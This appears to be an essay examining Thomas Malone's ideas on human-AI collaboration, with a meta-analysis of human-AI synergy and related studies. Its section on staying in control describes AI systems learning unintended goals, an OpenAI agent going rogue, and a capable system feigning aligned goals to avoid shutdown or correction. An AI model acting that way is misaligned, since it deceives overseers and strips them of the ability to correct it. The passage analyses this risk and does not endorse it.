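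In 2024 Malone still described AI to Asian Management Insights as "an increasingly valuable partner" in human groups. A partner shares at least some of the group's aims, whereas a species has its own needs and may compete with its neighbours. In Malone's scheme of five superminds, treating AI as a species would put it in an ecosystem with humans, where the most powerful members get what they want. He didn't draw this conclusion, and when MIT Sloan asked him about the dangers of AI, he went back to treating it as a tool, comparing it with knives, nuclear power, cars and unsafe bridges.

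Malone told MIT Sloan that he was less concerned about AI repeating past harms, such as biased hiring, than about it causing new and much bigger ones. His examples were robots that kill people and deception on a very large scale, such as simulated videos of real people. He told Asian Management Insights that he was worried about fake news, killer robots and addictive social media.

He has explained the last of these most fully. When Miller asked about distraction, Malone admitted that he checked the news on his phone several times a day when he shouldn't. He blamed the business model of many technology companies, whose real customers are advertisers, so that they profit from holding people's attention whether or not it is good for them. If users paid by subscription, he argued, the companies would have more reason to give them what they want. This is a good use of his framework, since it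 traces the harm to a market and suggests changing that market. Subscriptions wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a service that people can't stop using also gets more renewals.

### Would people stay in control?

All of these dangers come from people using AI badly or designing it for the wrong purpose. A different fear is that AI systems could pursue goals nobody intended and that people could lose the ability to stop them. Malone didn't raise this in the CSAIL podcast or the MIT Sloan interview, or when Asian Management Insights asked him directly about the perils of superminds. His public arguments in 2025 and 2026 have centred on learnright.

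Malone came closest to addressing the fear of losing control of AI when he told Asian Management Insights that people will probably still want to choose the goals of even very capable computers and judge the results by human values. He is very likely right about what people will want, but those who fear losing control doubt that people will be able to play that role.

Their case begins with how AI systems get their goals. Developers train a modern system by rewarding good outputs rather than writing its goals into code, then look at its behaviour to find out what it has learned to pursue. A system that learned a slightly different goal from the one intended might still behave perfectly in every test. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez wrote of superintelligent systems that "nobody knows how to specify what values those minds will have" in her introduction to a 2025 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo,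 a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project. In July 2026, after one of OpenAI's agents had gone rogue, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark told Democracy Now! that AI systems now "have goals on their own" that they can pursue in the world. He called the agent a "canary in the coal mine".

Judging the results is supposed to catch such mistakes, but that gets harder as AI does more. A manager can read a two-page report, but if a system delivers 10,000 pages of code overnight, the manager has to check a sample or trust another AI to check the rest. MIT Sloan's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, from 2026, treats this gap between what AI can do and what people can verify as an economic problem. It is also a safety problem if the system has a reason to hide something. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off or changes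 its goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal could do best by appearing to have the right one. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes this argument much further. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, Bateman and Soares (2025) discuss his view that superintelligent AI could destroy all humans within our lifetimes and that countries should band together to stop it.

One rogue agent doesn't establish anything that drastic, and Soares's conclusion depends on AI far more capable than its overseers. In 2018, Malone thought machines able to do everything better than people were probably many decades away, so he had some excuse for concentrating on nearer problems. That excuse is much weaker now, and the objection is a problem for his view if people can't properly check AI systems' work, even if those systems aren't superintelligent.

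Malone told Miller that in companies, "hierarchies aren't perfect order followers". Human managers can usually cope because they understand roughly what their employees are doing and can fire them if necessary. If people become managers of computers, as he expects, they will need a similar understanding of what the computers are doing and some way to remove them.

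## Do people and computers together do better than either alone?

Malone's advice to put computers in the group is based on the assumption that the group will do better as a result. He told Kara Miller on the CSAIL podcast that he and his colleagues had expected to find huge improvements easily. Finding them was "a lot harder than I thought", he told MIT CSAIL Alliances. They found some gains in their own experiments, but in other people's studies, adding a computer often made the results worse. He thought it was too early to call the combination a bad idea, because some examples are "amazingly powerful". But he said the field needed new theories or guidelines for when and how to combine people and computers.

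Malone added that good evaluation is surprisingly hard. Counting the spreadsheets a worker completes in a week is easy, but judging the quality of a short story or a piece of advertising copy is much harder.

### Better than whom?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of success. Human augmentation means that people with AI do better than people alone. Human-AI synergy is a harder test because they must also do better than AI alone.

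In one experiment they discuss, Cabrera and colleagues asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's predictions 69%. The augmentation was 69 − 55 = 14 percentage points, but the synergy was 69 − 73 = −4. A manager who compared only the staff's results before and after would see an improvement, even though the AI alone would have been more accurate.

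Cabrera's team tried the same design, with an equally accurate AI, on pictures of birds. People alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%, so augmentation and synergy were both 9 points.

In both tasks, people and the AI could have done better together than either did alone. If they made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right about 88% of the time on the reviews and 95% on the birds, and someone who always knew which to trust could reach those scores. The bird watchers came fairly close, but the review readers didn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at telling when the AI is wrong.

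### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues did a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. They searched three academic databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and registered their selection rules in advance. Each experiment had to measure the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They kept 74 of 5,126 papers, covering 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes.

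An effect size here is the difference between two average scores, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the scores) to make different tasks comparable. An effect of −0.23 means the combination scored a little under a quarter of a standard deviation lower.

| Comparison | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
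| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the stronger of the two did better alone than they did together. Almost 98% of the variation in the synergy results came from something other than sampling error, though, so the average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular team.

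In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as text or an image. Combining people and computers had significantly better results in creation tasks than in decision tasks, but only 34 effect sizes came from creation tasks, and their average gain could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the combination loses less in creation tasks is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it gains anything.

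The result depended most on whether people or the AI did better alone. On tasks where people did better, the combination outperformed both. This is awkward for Malone because there are fewer such tasks as AI improves.

Researchers had often studied whether it helps for the AI to explain its advice or state its confidence, but neither made a significant difference. Malone recommends giving people and computers the parts of the job each does best, but only three experiments divided the work in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22), with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87. In over 95% of the systems, a person heard the AI's advice and then made the final decision. In Malone's terms, these teams were tiny hierarchies with a person at the top, so the negative overall average mostly reflects one way of combining people and computers.

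### The limits of the result

The experiments are old by AI standards. The search window closed only seven months after ChatGPT's public release, and most of the studies tested systems that classify or predict. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that they had to leave out tasks that neither people nor computers can do alone, and that laboratory tasks may not resemble real work. They found no sign that journals had favoured positive results on synergy, but they did find signs of this for augmentation, so the augmentation effect of 0.64 may be too high.

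One of the journal's referees raised a different problem after reading an early draft that covered only 25 studies. According to the comments in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, the referee objected that people supervise AI in high-stakes work, such as diagnosing patients, because they worry about rare, serious errors, not average performance. For example, an AI working alone might make 100 mistakes in 10,000 cases, five of which cost $1 million each. With a human checker, there might be 200 mistakes, because the checker sometimes overrules good advice, but only one that costs $1 million. Accuracy would fall from 99% to 98%, but the company would still be far better off. The published paper accepts this point and recommends measures that account for how serious different errors are.

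The draft also reported two experiments in which people using GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, wrote web-page code more efficiently than either people or GPT-3 could alone. The same referee suspected that GPT-4, which had just come out, might already have reversed this result. Malone's team dropped the experiments from the final version.

### How Malone presented it

Charter covered the study in July 2024, before the journal published it, and Psychology Today covered it in November. The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence lists both headlines in its *Recent Press*. Charter's is about "how to get the most out of combining humans and AI", and Psychology Today's is a question about how synergistic the combination is.

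Malone called the result "our most surprising finding" in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, from February 2025. He said many people would have expected the combination of people and computers to do quite a bit better, but "it was statistically significantly worse". He thought companies would be wrong to give up on collaboration because of this, and that they needed to learn more about what works and redesign the whole process instead of just handing out subtasks.

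Malone reported the negative results plainly, but the positive results were presented more strongly than the data supported. According to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the paper, collaborations on many creative tasks were "often better than the best of humans or AI working independently". Malone said that creating text, images, music and video offered some of the most promising opportunities. That is a reasonable view, but the average gain on creative tasks was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

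### Can people learn to do better?

Later research gives Malone some support. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same 74 studies and found that most didn't give participants a fair chance to learn. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether the participants' answers were right. Without that feedback, it is hard to learn when to trust the AI's advice.

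Only ten of the studies gave such feedback. Average synergy was 0.12 with it and −0.17 without it, and the interval for the difference just included zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its advice, with average synergy of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. This may be why explanations looked useless in the original analysis. But as Berger and colleagues acknowledge, no study had assigned feedback at random, so something else about those ten studies could explain the difference. In three studies with detailed records, people learned to follow an AI that performed better than they did when they had useful signals. Even following it perfectly would only bring them level with the AI, and to beat it they would also have to spot its mistakes.

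Another approach is to pool the judgements, so that nobody has to weigh the advice. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI were more accurate than either kind alone, because people and AI make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out. If three diagnosticians are each right 80% of the time and err independently, for example, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, it stays at 80%. The study is probably the best evidence for Malone's view, since the improvement comes from changing how the group decides. Pooling judgements is closer to his democracies than to his hierarchies.

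How people use AI matters too. Fortune (2026) reported an experiment in which people used AI to recommend a brand and write a memo to a chief executive. Those who kept control of the analysis were the most accurate. Those who worked back and forth with the AI wrote equally persuasive memos, but its confident mistakes sometimes misled them. MIT Sloan's *5 things to consider when working with AI* (June 2026) adds that people rely on AI less blindly if they stop to think about why they are accepting its advice. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025) reports that the economist Alex Moehring gave AI to fact-checkers and radiologists and got disappointing results.

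### When advice hurts

In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of when AI advice helps people. In the model, whether it helps depends on how good the AI is, how much of its evidence the person already has, and how the person combines the advice with their own judgment.

Suppose a worker has ten equally useful clues to a yes-or-no question and is right 76% of the time. An AI with four new clues would raise this to about 80% if the worker weighted all fourteen equally. But if the AI's four clues are among the worker's ten and the worker treats the advice as new evidence, those four count twice, and accuracy falls to about 75% under the model's formula. Kong and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. A perfectly rational worker would never do worse than either source alone, so in the model any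 loss comes from how people use the advice.

If half of the AI's evidence overlaps with that worker's, and the worker takes the AI's advice at face value, the AI alone beats the team once its accuracy passes about 82%. The advice to managers is therefore to withhold a weak AI, share a moderately good one, and let a strong one decide alone. In an earlier paper, *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) concluded that automation eventually does better than collaboration if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it.

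Kong and colleagues then applied the model to an existing experiment, in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. Workers scored 61.2% alone and 82.4% with AI, a very large augmentation. Teams using the stronger system, OpenAI's GPT-4o, showed no synergy, scoring 85.1% against 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. Teams using Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model from Meta, scored 79.5% against 78.7% for the model alone, too close to tell which did better.

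In the MIT News article *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, Zewe (2026) introduced the research with the danger of AI telling people what they already know. In this experiment, though, the bigger problem was distrust. Only about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence overlapped with the workers', but the workers gave the AI's evidence roughly a quarter of the weight it deserved. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they took its answer 70% of the time. A simulated rule that took it 92% of the time raised the team's score to 87.7%, which was still no better than GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the workers beat the simulated rule by 1.4 points, probably because they could read the AI's reasoning and see where it went wrong.

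### What is "the rest"?

In March 2024, Malone told Asian Management Insights that computers could do things like arithmetic and some pattern recognition, and "people can do the rest". In October, in the press release for the meta-analysis, he also assigned AI background research, predictions and data analysis, while people would "spot nuances and apply contextual understanding".

Computers can now do much more, including original research that Malone's 2024 division of work would have left to people. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

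The agents fit his definition of a supermind, which allows groups made up only of computers. The case also supports his oldest idea, that groups can accomplish what individuals can't. But it fits poorly with his advice to start with a human group and add computers, because there was little for a person to do in this group. Spending one minute on each agent's work would have taken a person 167 hours, nearly twice as long as the agents took to find the proof.

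Malone could reply that the agents weren't the whole group. People posed the problem long ago, and people at OpenAI decided to work on it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, though OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which needs no outside force and was made with a lot of help from AI. Terence Tao described it that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. People working with AI can evidently still do first-rate research, but nobody has shown that this was synergy, because that would require knowing what AI alone would have done with the same problem.

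This reply also makes Malone's advice very easy to satisfy, because almost any project has a person somewhere near the beginning or end. One person who picks a problem for 10,000 agents does far less than "the rest".

Malone's better reply builds on his remark that mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a finished proof. No program can settle whether a hospital has treated a dying patient kindly or whether a town should build a new road. Somebody has to decide what counts as a good result, and he expects people to keep that role as they set goals for computers. According to his MIT Sloan faculty page, he similarly told the Boston Globe that work in certain industries calls for empathy, ethical judgement and skill at cooperating with others.

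This is a good reason to keep people in charge of aims and values, but a weaker reason to have them check every answer, because the experiments suggest that people often make an AI's decisions worse when it is better at the task than they are. A hospital that wants doctors to review an AI's diagnoses could randomly assign some cases to the AI alone and others to the AI and a doctor. It should then compare the harm from the worst mistakes as well as the average accuracy.
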